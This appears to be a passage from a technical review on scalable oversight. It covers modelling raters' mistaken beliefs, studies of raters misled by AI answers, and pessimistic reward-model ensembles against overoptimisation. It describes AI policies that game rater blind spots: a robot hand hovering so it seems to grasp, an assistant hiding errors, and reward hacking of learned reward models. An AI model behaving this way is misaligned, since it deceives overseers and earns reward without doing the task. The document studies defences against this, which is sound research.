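Accounting for the rater's belief led to the best policy in three of the four cases, and ordinary training did so in none. However, Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second row to luck, because the feedback in both error-hiding cases left the rater's values partly undetermined.

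A successful installation produces the same message whether or not the assistant was discarding errors, so the rater's choices reveal only the average value of these two kinds of success. If the rater thinks they are equally likely, values of 6 and 6 explain the choices as well as values of 0 and 12, but under the second pair the assistant should discard errors. In another example, values that fit all of the feedback lead to a worse policy than ordinary training would produce. A developer who knows the rater's beliefs exactly can therefore do worse than one who ignores them, if training selects the wrong values among those that fit.

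### Features and weights

People don't really assign probabilities to every possible sequence of events on a computer. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that people think in terms of features, such as whether the hand grasps the ball. Each outcome has a true strength f for each feature. The rater, having seen some or all of the outcome, believes in a strength b, which may be different. The rater also has a weight w for each feature, positive for things they like and negative for things they dislike. With two features,

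true value = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂

feedback = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂

Because the weights are the same in both equations, the developer can solve for them using the believed strengths and the feedback, then apply them to the true strengths.

Suppose a rater cares about whether the hand grasps the ball and whether it scrapes the table, and scores two clips:

| Clip | True strengths (grasp, scrape) | Believed strengths (grasp, scrape) | Feedback |
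|---|---|---|---|
| Hand hovers in front of the ball | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 4 |
| Hand grasps the ball and scrapes the table | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |

The hovering clip gives w₁ = 4. The other clip gives w₁ + w₂ = 1, so w₂ = −3. The developer now knows that a clean grasp is worth 4 and that hovering is worth 0, even though the rater gave hovering a 4 and never saw a clean grasp.

Now suppose the rater thinks that a hand can't grasp the ball without scraping the table. In every clip the believed strengths are either (1, 1), with feedback of 1, or (0, 0), with feedback of 0. The developer learns only that w₁ + w₂ = 1. The weights could be 4 and −3, 1 and 0, or −3 and 4, so a grasp without a scrape could be worth 4, 1 or −3. More clips wouldn't help unless the rater believed that one of them showed only a grasp or only a scrape.

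This ambiguity would be harmless if grasping and scraping really always happened together, because the developer would never need to value them separately. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the feedback determines the value of every possible outcome. A model is complete whenever the true strengths of each possible outcome are a weighted sum of strengths that the rater has believed in. In the first example, a scrape without a grasp is (0, 1), which equals (1, 1) − (1, 0), so its value is the difference between the two pieces of feedback, 1 − 4 = −3.

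The evaluator doesn't have to judge every output correctly. In another of the paper's examples, an evaluator scores four pieces of code and misses a security vulnerability in one of them. Since the evaluator believes that none of the code is vulnerable, the feedback is consistent with any weight on vulnerabilities, even a positive one. Adding a fifth piece of code with a vulnerability that the evaluator notices determines the weight. The evaluator can still miss the first vulnerability, as long as the developer knows that they miss it.

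Prior knowledge can replace some of the evaluator's feedback. Lang and Forré imagine a child, Alice, who judges stories by four features. Her feedback on four suitably varied stories is enough to find the weight she gives each feature. If the developer already knows that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to exactly the same degree, three stories are enough.

### Letting an AI model stand in for the list of features

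Nobody has a list of the features that a real rater cares about, so Lang and Forré ask when a developer could use a different belief model in place of the true one. The substitute has to cover the true model. This means that for any weights the rater might have, some weights in the substitute produce the same feedback on every observation and the same value for every outcome. For instance, if the rater cares about damage to the table, a model that lists scratches and dents separately can cover the rater's model by giving both the same weight. If a covering model is also complete, any weights in it that fit the feedback will give the right values.

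A more detailed substitute is more likely to cover the true model, but it may also leave more ambiguity. Lang and Forré show this with a robot hand and a button on a 2 × 2 grid. A rater views the grid from below, where some arrangements look the same as their mirror images. If a model allows mirror images to have different values, the feedback doesn't determine those values. Requiring mirror images to have equal values removes the ambiguity, and the model still covers a rater who doesn't care about orientation.

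Their practical proposal is to use the features of a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model. Such a model computes thousands of internal numbers as it processes a document or video, and researchers have found that many human concepts correspond to weighted sums of these numbers. The developer would first give the rater's view of the AI's work to a version of the model with the same blind spots as the rater, and use its internal numbers as the believed strengths. The developer would then find weights that predict the rater's feedback from those numbers. To get the reward for training, the developer would give an unrestricted version of the model the full record of what the AI did and apply the same weights to its internal numbers. The developer doesn't need to know how the numbers translate into human concepts, as long as a translation exists.

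Lang and Forré regard the rater's blind spots as the most speculative part. If the rater is only missing information, the developer can withhold the same information from the model. If the rater sees everything but doesn't understand it, they suggest asking the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using a less capable version from earlier in its training. But a model told to answer like a person may still represent the truth internally, since researchers can sometimes detect from a model's internal numbers that a statement is false even when the model answers that it is true.

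A capable model may also have an internal number for whether a person would approve of what they see. That number would predict the feedback very well, so the fitted weights might rely on it. The reward would then measure approval instead of value, and the robot would go back to hovering. This is the human simulator from *Eliciting latent knowledge* in another form. In Lang and Forré's terms, the belief model would no longer be complete, because two sets of weights would fit the feedback but disagree about the outcomes that raters misjudge. Their paper is entirely theoretical, so it doesn't test whether this would happen in practice.

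### Values and mistakes can explain the same behaviour

All of this takes the rater's beliefs as given. There are strong reasons to think that they cannot also be inferred from the rater's behaviour without further assumptions.

Paul Christiano's essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* gives an informal version of the argument. Working out what a person wants would be hard even if we had unlimited computing power and knew what the person would do in every possible situation. An AI that copies the person will make the same mistakes. To do better, it has to know which actions were mistakes, so the main part of the problem is modelling the person's errors.

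Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn this into a proof. They describe a person as a pair, consisting of a reward function (what the person wants) and a planner (how wants turn into actions, including all of the person's biases). Many different pairs produce the same actions. Take a rater who approves of clips in which the hand seems to grasp the ball:

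| What the rater wants | How the rater chooses |
|---|---|
| The ball to be in the hand | Misjudges depth but otherwise chooses well |
| The ball to look as if it is in the hand | Sees clearly and chooses well |
| The ball not to be in the hand | Misjudges depth and picks whatever seems worse |
| Nothing in particular | Chooses this way regardless of wants |

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. Whatever an AI then does on the person's behalf, it will fall short under some reward function by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

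Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't help to identify what the person wants. Each explanation pairs what the person wants with how they act on it, and its simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Every pair has to reproduce the person's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself. Describing someone who wants nothing and acts this way regardless, or someone who wants exactly what they do, takes only a line or two more than that minimum. The sensible explanation is probably longer because it has to specify which actions are mistakes. Reversing both halves of it, to describe a person who wants the opposite and always aims away from it, adds almost nothing to the length. Lengths depend on the programming language, so one could design a language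 to favour the sensible explanation, but that would require already knowing which explanation is sensible.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need assumptions about what people want or how they err that we can't get from observation. They call these "normative assumptions". They note that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, which suggests that we already share such assumptions.

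Lang and Forré's method is consistent with this result because it doesn't try to infer beliefs from feedback. Feedback of 4 on the hovering clip could come from a weight of 4 and full belief in the grasp, or from a weight of 8 and half belief. The developer has to learn about the belief in some other way, most obviously by asking the rater whether the hand was holding the ball. The answer is also behaviour, so treating it as an honest report is an assumption, but most people would accept it, and it is much weaker than assuming that the rater makes no mistakes. A belief about where a robot hand is can also be checked against the facts, unlike a person's values as a whole. Asking is less useful when the rater has no idea what they have overlooked.

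### How accurate does the belief model have to be?

A wrong model of a person can be worse than a vague one. Many methods assume that people usually choose the better option and slip at random. If someone repeatedly makes the same mistake and takes the worse of two options nine times out of ten, a program that assumes random slips will infer that they prefer it, by about 2.2 units when β = 1. Lang and colleagues cite work by Skalse and Abate (2022) on how a wrong model of human choice leads to wrong conclusions about what people value. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn people's biases from data instead of specifying them in advance, but they still needed assumptions, such as that the person is close to rational.

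Against this, Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, provided that exact knowledge of the beliefs would have left no ambiguity. How small depends on how clearly the rater's beliefs distinguish the features. Take the rater whose true weights are 4 for grasping and −3 for scraping, and suppose the developer's estimate of one believed strength is too high by 0.05:

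| Believed strengths in the two clips | Developer's mistaken estimate for the first clip | Inferred weights |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (1, 1) | (1, 0.05) | 4.16 and −3.16 |
| (1, 0.9) and (1, 1) | (1, 0.95) | 7 and −6 |

In the first row the inferred weights are off by about 0.16. In the second row, where the rater saw almost the same thing in both clips, they are off by 3. The backward correction for error rates has the same weakness when J is small, because in both cases the developer divides by a small number. The developer can address this before collecting any feedback by choosing outputs that the rater will see as clearly different.

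### What people believe about answers from a capable AI

A belief model also needs data on how raters go wrong. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that there has been remarkably little research on the human judgements behind AI training. They list biased judgement and the difficulty of verifying expert work among the main bottlenecks.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on a common situation in which raters know that an AI is usually right and must decide whether it is right this time. In the first, 192 people answered four difficult two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban (an invented language). They gave a probability for each answer, discussed the question with GPT-3.5, then gave a new probability. GPT-3.5 had answered exactly three of each person's four questions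 correctly when asked them directly beforehand.

People were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% after it, but they would have been right 75% of the time if they had always accepted the AI's answer. On average, the conversations multiplied the odds that people gave to the AI's answer by about 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong. Someone who began 50% confident in the answer would have ended at 82% if it was right and 69% if it was wrong. So people could partly tell right answers from wrong ones, but wrong answers still persuaded them.

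The second experiment gave people more time and better tools. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. Participants gave a probability for each question before reading GPT-4's answer, after reading it, and again after researching the question online for about 20 minutes. The AI was again right 75% of the time, but participants knew only that it was right most of the time. Half of them also received a list of questions, written by the AI, to help them check its answer.

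The lists didn't help. Participants who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. More worryingly, the online research made participants more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. This was also true of a later group of 39, who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

If a person interprets evidence correctly, their confidence in wrong answers should fall on average, though it will sometimes rise for a particular answer. Participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose, which suggests that they were misreading the evidence or looking for it selectively. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Participants may have become more confident whenever they confirmed any of the AI's claims, even though a wrong answer can contain many true claims. But only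 a quarter of the AI's answers were wrong, so a few questions with misleading search results could have contributed to the rise.

Another ten people did the research without seeing the AI's answers, and they were also right 73% of the time. Their verdicts might still be far more useful for oversight. Someone who always accepts the AI's answer will be right 75% of the time, but their J is zero because they accept every wrong answer as well as every right one. If independent researchers were right 73% of the time whether or not the AI was, they would agree with 73% of its right answers and 27% of its wrong ones, which gives a J of 0.46. The real figure is probably lower, since questions that are hard for the AI are likely to be hard for people too. Still, the comparison suggests that developers should collect a rater's own judgement before showing them the AI's.

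These experiments tested only simple forms of help, on questions with two possible answers, using models from 2023. In the version published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues say that their results provide little evidence about how promising scalable oversight is more broadly. They also reanalysed an earlier study in which people working with an AI did better than either alone. The participants may have done well by answering the questions they knew and deferring to the AI on the rest, a strategy that stops working once the AI knows everything the person does.

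### Separating leniency from discernment

A rater who accepts too many wrong answers may be unable to recognise them or may simply be too willing to accept what an AI says. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, measures the two separately. It assumes that each answer gives the rater some impression of quality, that impressions of right and wrong answers follow overlapping bell curves, and that the rater accepts any answer whose impression exceeds a threshold. The distance between the two curves, in standard deviations, measures discernment:

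d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) = 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A rater who accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones has a d′ of 1.28 + 0.84, or about 2.1, and a J of 0.70. If this rater hears that the AI is nearly always right, they might become more lenient and accept 97% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. J then falls to 0.57, but d′ is still about 2.1, because the rater can tell right from wrong as well as before.

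Leniency and low discernment have different solutions. A developer can compensate for leniency by asking raters how confident they are and counting only confident acceptances. Low discernment requires better-informed raters or more help for them. Some proposals for AI oversight would have judges rate each claim in an argument separately, which would measure their discernment in detail and show whether they are more confident when they are right.

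That check should come before any attempt to weight ratings by confidence. In its research agenda *Cognitive Science*, the UK AI Security Institute asks whether developers could improve training by weighting confident ratings more heavily or by pooling several people's ratings. Both could reduce random errors. But if research makes most people more confident in the same wrong answers, as it seems to have done in Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, weighting by confidence would strengthen the error and pooling would not remove it.

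Signal detection theory is also a much simpler error model than Lang and Forré's, and it doesn't explain why a rater believed any of the answers. Like a pair of error rates, d′ and the threshold describe the rater's performance on a particular set of answers, so d′, like J, can fall during training.

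## How is pessimism built into a learned reward?

Modelling a rater's mistakes takes knowledge that developers often lack. A simpler precaution is to lower each score in proportion to its uncertainty, whatever the cause. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) states the principle as "Behave as though the world was plausibly worse than you observed it to be."

Pessimism makes overestimates less common but underestimates more common. This is usually a good tradeoff when answers are selected for high scores, because that selection favours overestimated answers, and underestimating one good answer does little harm if another is nearly as good.

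### Where reward models go wrong

A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, which many scoring rules can fit equally well. Suppose raters have compared summaries of 20 to 40 words and tended to prefer the longer ones. One rule gives a point for every 20 words, without limit. Another does the same up to 40 words, then subtracts a point for every further 20. The two rules give identical scores up to 40 words, so they fit the comparisons equally well. But a 100-word summary gets 5 points under the first rule and −1 under the second.

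Optimisation tends to move outputs into the region where such rules differ. In best-of-n selection, a program samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, used a reward model this way on grade-school maths problems. As n grew, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at n = 512. They explain that larger samples contain more unusual answers, and that a reward model is accurate only on typical ones.

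Training can overrate rare answers even when the data cover good answers well, because an answer that wins its only comparison by luck has a perfect record. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proves that one sample of a poor answer can mislead many methods of training on preferences, and that keeping the model close to its starting point does not add enough pessimism to prevent this.

### Disagreement as a sign of doubt

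If several scoring rules fit the data, a developer can train several reward models and see where their scores differ. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of a language model with different random seeds, then turned each copy into five reward models, again using different seeds. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. At the largest size, for instance, they predicted raters' choices between summaries 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 new answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time. Disagreement grew further when a language model was trained on one reward model's scores.

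An ensemble is a group of models used together. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three rules for combining the models' scores. In the table, the ensemble consists of the two rules for summaries, and λ (the weight on the variance) is 0.1.

| Combined score | 40 words | 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 2 |
| Minimum | 2 | −1 |
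| Mean − λ × variance | 2 | 1.1 |

A system trained on the unlimited rule alone would write ever longer summaries. The mean neither rewards nor penalises going beyond 40 words, but it would reward the extra length if the unlimited rule rose a little faster. The minimum and the variance rule both favour stopping at 40. Coste and colleagues point out that one model that overestimates badly enough can make the mean too high, while the minimum is too high only if every model overestimates. Using the minimum applies maximin to the ensemble, with each model's score treated as one possible truth.

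Taking the minimum also requires the models' scores to be on a common scale. Reward models learn from comparisons, so adding 5 to all of one model's scores for a question leaves its predictions unchanged. But that model's score would then rarely be the lowest. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this with a small training penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

### An adversary who pays for distance

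The three rules look like separate inventions, but Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all of them from one formula. It comes from a game. Each of K reward models starts with the same weight, p = 1/K. An adversary may move weight towards the models with low scores, but pays β times the distance between the new weights q and the old ones. The pessimistic score is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

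minimum over q of [ Σ qᵢrᵢ + β Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ) ]

Here rᵢ is the score from model i, and the logarithms are natural. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It is zero if the adversary leaves the weights unchanged and grows as the weights move.

To solve the game, let C be the average of exp(−r/β) over the models, and consider the weights

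qᵢ* = pᵢ exp(−rᵢ/β) / C

These add up to one and favour low scores. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives rᵢ = −β log(qᵢ*/pᵢ) − β log C. If we substitute this for rᵢ, the adversary's total becomes

−β log C + β Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/qᵢ*)

The remaining sum is the distance between q and q*, which is never negative and is zero only when they are equal. The adversary's best choice is therefore q*, and what remains is the formula:

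pessimistic score = −β log( average of exp(−r/β) )

A large β heavily penalizes moving weight, so the result is close to the mean score. In this case, exp(−r/β) is close to 1 − r/β, its average is close to 1 − mean/β, and the logarithm of that average is close to −mean/β. Multiplying by −β gives the mean. A more exact approximation gives mean − variance/(2β), which is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β). This version is exact if the scores follow a normal distribution.

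When β is small, the lowest scores dominate the average. If m of the K models share the lowest score, the formula gives approximately that score plus β log(K/m). The extra term is the penalty for moving all the weight onto those m models. It vanishes as β approaches zero, leaving only the lowest score.

### Ten reward models and one doubtful answer

Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer +1 and two score it −1. The mean is 0.6, the minimum is −1 and the variance is 0.64. With β = 1, the average of exp(−r) is 0.8 × 0.368 + 0.2 × 2.718 = 0.838, and the negative logarithm of that is about 0.18. The adversary in the game raises the combined weight of the two low models from 20% to 65%, which lowers the average score to −0.298. Adding the penalty of 0.474 for changing the weights gives the same total of about 0.18.

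| β | Adversary's weight on the two low models | Formula | Mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 65% | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 99.9% | −0.60 | −0.68 |
| 0.1 | nearly 100% | −0.84 | −2.60 |

At β = 0.1, the variance shortcut gives −2.6, although no model scores the answer below −1. The full formula can't go below the lowest score, because the adversary can only reweight scores that some model has given. The shortcut treats the scores as a bell curve with no lower limit, and in this example it falls below the minimum whenever β is less than 0.2. At β = 1 the shortcut is not pessimistic enough, giving 0.28 instead of 0.18, because it ignores that the dissenting scores are all on the low side.

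Hahami and colleagues still recommend the shortcut as a default for small ensembles. With five models, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71% even when the scores follow a bell curve, and finer details of the distribution are even harder to estimate. The exact formula also has a problem with few models. It tends to give too high a value, partly because a small sample may contain none of the worst scores. A sensible compromise might be to use the shortcut but never let it go below the lowest score in the ensemble.

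The developer still has to choose β. Hahami and colleagues set it equal to the β that sets the strength of the usual training penalty for moving away from the starting model. Weakening that penalty then automatically increases pessimism. This is convenient and works in the right direction, but they acknowledge that the two settings serve different purposes and needn't be equal.

Uncertainty alone doesn't justify this caution, because someone who wanted the expected score would use the mean. Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic version of the formula, β log(average of exp(r/β)), from a Bayesian argument in which the probability that an answer counts as ideal rises exponentially with its reward. For the ten models at β = 1, this version gives 0.81, which is above the mean because the models disagree. The pessimism comes entirely from choosing to plan for an adversary, and the case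 for planning that way rests on the reasons Shlegeris categorized, especially selection for errors.

### What ensembles achieved

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules in an artificial setting where they knew the "true" score of every answer. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human judgement and labelled pairs of answers. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters. They then trained five small reward models, which differed only in their random seeds, on the labels.

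In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers, ensembles of models with 44 million parameters improved the final true score over a single model by about 30% when labels were clean and by up to about 75% when labels were flipped. Reward scores have no natural zero, so these percentages are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size. With flipped labels, selecting by the mean eventually lowered the true score, but selecting by the minimum or the variance rule did not.

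When a language model was trained on the scores instead, the two cautious rules reduced the decline but stopped it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a single reward model, stopping the decline required a penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably hurt performance. With flipped labels, the variance among the five models grew about 2.5-fold when training used the mean, but only by about 20% under the variance rule. This suggests that training on the mean found answers that some of the models overrated, and that caution helped by avoiding them.

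Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and got less encouraging results. They selected summaries by the mean score of five reward models and counted how often a larger reward model preferred the selected summary to the starting model's. This win rate was 85.3% for a single reward model, 87.3% for five that shared a pretraining run, and 90% for five from different pretraining runs. Sharing a pretraining run takes less compute, and Coste and colleagues had used this kind of ensemble, but here it gained only two points over a single model. The rule for combining scores made little difference. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was worse overall, though cautious rules did slightly better with the smaller reward models.

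The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it may have shared their errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a separate language model to rate the outputs, the ensembles still beat single models, but the ratings also showed more cases in which further training made the outputs worse.

### Errors that every model shares

Eisenstein and colleagues looked at how the outputs changed during training to see what was going wrong. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in their helpfulness data were lists. After training on an ensemble's scores, about half of the model's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original text. A model trained for factual accuracy instead wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which gave it fewer chances to make errors. The ensembles prevented none of these changes, because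 every member rewarded them.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that disagreement among the models in an ensemble is a good guide to answers near the border between good and bad, but that far from the training data all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. In the summaries example, this would happen if every model had learned the unlimited rule.

The limit that Moya and colleagues proved for a single verifier's verdicts has a counterpart for ensembles. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that it is impossible to detect a shared error from the scores alone. Suppose five judges score an answer at 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9. If its true quality is 8, their errors are −1, 0, 0, 0 and +1. If its true quality is 3, their errors are +4, +5, +5, +5 and +6. The scores and the disagreement are the same in both cases. As with a single verifier, telling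 the cases apart requires outside evidence or an assumption about how the judges err.

Partly shared errors limit what a developer can gain by adding judges. If J judges have equal error variance σ² and an average correlation ρ between their errors, the error of their mean score has variance

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

When the correlation between judges' errors is ρ = 0.5, using five judges reduces the variance to 60% of a single judge's, and no number of judges can reduce it below 50%. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four real judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. Selection can still exploit the remaining error. Afrin and Shihab show that when errors follow a bell curve, the largest error among K answers grows roughly with √(log K), so going from 32 answers to 1,024 makes it about 41% larger.

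They also compared rules for combining judges' scores on 120 grade-school maths questions, with five judges and 32 candidate answers per question. Selecting by the mean score gave 12 correct answers and selecting by the minimum gave 13, while the best single judge got 9. A difference of one answer is no evidence for either rule. The test was also weak, because only 3% of the model's answers were correct and more than half of the questions had no correct answer among the 32.

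### What the formula assumes about calibration

If all ten reward models give +1 to a bad answer, the formula gives +1 at every value of β, because the adversary has no lower score to move weight to. The shortcut also gives +1, because the variance is zero. The formula measures uncertainty only by the spread of the scores, so it will be as cautious as intended only if that spread is calibrated, meaning that the true reward falls far from the mean as often as the spread implies.

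Even moderate miscalibration can make the penalty much too small. With a bell curve, the penalty is the variance divided by 2β. If the real standard deviation is twice what the ensemble shows, the real variance is four times as large, so the developer applies only a quarter of the penalty the formula would give for the real variance. Under the older variance rule, the developer could choose a larger λ to compensate for such an error. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that fixing λ at 1/(2β) removes that option.

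They partly blame the way reward models usually learn. The training data record only which answer won, so an answer that 51% of raters would prefer gets the same label as one that 99% would. They propose collecting degrees of confidence and training with the Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome. This should help on answers like those in the data, but it seems less likely to help with outputs that raters never saw or mistakes that raters share. Their paper is theoretical, so it doesn't test whether calibrated reward models would make the formula work better than the older rules.

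### Training one reward model to be pessimistic

An ensemble also takes extra memory and computing time, which *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) gives as a reason to look for cheaper measures of doubt. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, do without a measure of doubt and make a single reward model pessimistic. Their method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model and repeats three steps:

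1. Sample 64 answers to a prompt and select the one that the reward model scores highest.
2. Adjust the reward model to lower that answer's score relative to an ordinary answer.
3. In the same adjustment, penalise the reward model for predicting the raters' choices less well.

High scores that the data support tend to remain, because lowering them would make the predictions worse, but PET can lower high scores that rest on extrapolation without this effect. In the earlier example, it could replace the unlimited rule with the one that peaks at 40 words and still predict equally well. PET is closer to a true worst case than an ensemble is, because it searches all the scoring rules that the network can represent and that fit the data reasonably well, not just the five or ten that training produced.

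Xu and colleagues tested PET on summaries of online posts, using models with a billion parameters. The figures are the percentages of cases in which an AI judge preferred the model's summary to a human-written one.

| How the scores were used | Ordinary reward model | Pessimistic reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 16 | 28.4 | 38.2 |
| Best of 64 | 32.0 | 39.2 |
| Best of 128 | 34.2 | 36.8 |
| Training, with a penalty for moving from the start | 40.2 | 36.0 |
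| Training, without the penalty | 7.2 | 40.8 |

In the last row, where there was no penalty, training on the ordinary reward model ruined the summaries, while training on the pessimistic one gave the best result in the table. The summarizer trained on the pessimistic one had moved about ten times as far from its starting point as the one trained with both the pessimistic reward model and the penalty, so distance alone was a poor guide to harm. Using both together seems to have been too cautious.

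The best result with pessimism was only 0.6 points above the best without it. In this test, PET reduced dependence on the penalty but hardly improved the summaries. In a second task, writing positive film reviews, the classifier that graded the results had also supplied the training labels, so there was no doubt about the true score. PET reached 98.3%, against 95.0% for the best of the other methods. Its theoretical guarantee assumes that the network can represent the true reward, and it guarantees good results only relative to policies that the data cover.

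Yu and colleagues also use a single reward model, but penalise answers for being unfamiliar. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal numbers on typical answers. The network predicts badly on answers unlike those it trained on, so they use its prediction error as the measure of doubt and subtract a multiple of it from the reward. They trained the network only on answers to grade-school maths problems (GSM8K), then tried the method on harder maths and a varied set of reasoning tasks. These are the percentages of correct answers when selecting from 512 candidates.

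| Test | Reward model alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

Unlike disagreement, this measure could flag an answer that every reward model scores highly, provided the answer looks unusual, but it would miss a bad answer that looks typical. Ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar answer did nearly as well on the first test and better on the other two, so the results reflect the weakness of this reward model as much as the value of pessimism. Part of the gain may also come from formatting. In Yu and colleagues' example, the answer the reward model scored highest was long, wrong and missing the required final line, while the cautious choice was short, correct and properly formatted.

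### Pessimism without a separate reward model

Many developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on raters' choices. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the standard method, the model learns to make preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, relative to the starting model. The change in an answer's probability acts as an implied reward, and training can exploit errors in this reward too.

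*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) applies the minimum rule to this setting. Its method, PEPO, splits the preference data into separate parts and trains one model on each. To answer a question, PEPO puts the models' probabilities on a common scale, takes the lowest one for each possible answer, and rescales the results to sum to one.

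Suppose two models assign these probabilities to three answers, and ignore the correction:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Model 2 | 50% | 5% | 45% |
| Lower of the two | 50% | 5% | 10% |
| After rescaling | 77% | 8% | 15% |

Both models favour answer A, so its share rises. Answers B and C each get substantial probability from only one model, so they lose most of their share. A program can't list every possible answer to a real question, so it draws one from a single model and accepts it with a probability equal to the lower of the two models' probabilities for that answer, divided by the probability from the model it was drawn from. This takes about 1.5 attempts on average in the example, and more when the models' probabilities differ more. For most of their experiments, Barla and colleagues used a faster approximation that applies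 the rule one token at a time.

PEPO was compared with plain DPO and two other methods that build in pessimism. Models were trained on a public dataset whose answers came from many AI systems, then compared with the starting models on a standard set of instructions. Plain DPO's win rate rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped, while PEPO's levelled off, using three models for Llama-3.1-8B and two for Mistral-7B. At each method's best point, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons with Llama and 87.2% with Mistral, against 70.7% and 82.8% for the better of the two other pessimistic methods. Those two methods' guarantees require some knowledge of how the answers were produced, which this dataset doesn't provide.

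Adding more models eventually made PEPO worse with Mistral, because each one learned from a smaller share of the data. The theory predicts this, and under it the ensemble should be the smallest that is still reliably pessimistic. PEPO is guaranteed to do nearly as well as any policy whose answers the data cover, given enough comparisons. But the proof treats every prompt and answer as a separate case, so the data it requires grows with the number of both. A language model has far too many possible answers for that, and has to generalise from the ones it has seen.

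## What does too much caution cost, and can it be tuned to observed failures?

An ensemble penalty steers an AI system away from doubtful answers but usually leaves it another answer to give. Caution reduces usefulness more when the only safe alternative is to do nothing, which is the option maximin selected in the earlier table of three policies.

### When doing nothing always wins

The paralysis argument starts from two assumptions: doing nothing is worth 0 whatever mistakes the evaluator has made, and every other action is worth less than 0 under at least one of the error patterns considered. Every other action then has a worst-case value below 0, so an agent using maximin always does nothing.

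Maximin can reject each action because of a different error pattern, even an extremely unlikely one. Suppose repair A to a program is worth 10 under one error pattern and −1 under another, and repair B is worth −1 under the first and 10 under the second. One of the repairs is good whichever pattern is real, but maximin rejects both. Choosing between them by coin toss has an expected value of 4.5 under either pattern, which is better than doing nothing. But if the set also includes a third pattern in which both repairs do harm, maximin rejects the coin toss too.

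Collecting more data often doesn't help either. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2023) studies a policy maker who must choose between a new policy and the status quo, using data that may not settle which is better, however much there is. It proves that in a broad class of such problems, maximin keeps the status quo whatever the data are. A rule that adopts the new policy after some results has some chance of adopting it when it is harmful, so its worst expected value is below zero. Never adopting it guarantees zero. Savage's ladder owner, who ignored a good test, was in much the same position.

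### The size of the set

Suppose an evaluator has accepted 100 answers. Using a right answer gains 1 and using a wrong one loses 4, so if K of the answers are wrong, using them all is worth (100 − K) − 4K = 100 − 5K. Under maximin, a developer who thinks that up to 19 could be wrong will use the answers, because the worst case is +5, while one who thinks that up to 21 could be wrong won't, because the worst case is −5. Both follow the same rule, so their decisions differ only because they assume different upper limits on K.

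Minimax regret doesn't lead the developer to do nothing, because regret includes the gains lost through inaction. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) gives a formula for dividing a population between two treatments that also applies here. If using all the answers could gain up to G or lose up to L compared with doing nothing, the rule is to use a randomly chosen fraction G/(G + L) of them.

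| Most answers that could be wrong | Worst value of using all | Share used under maximin | Share used under minimax regret | Largest loss accepted |
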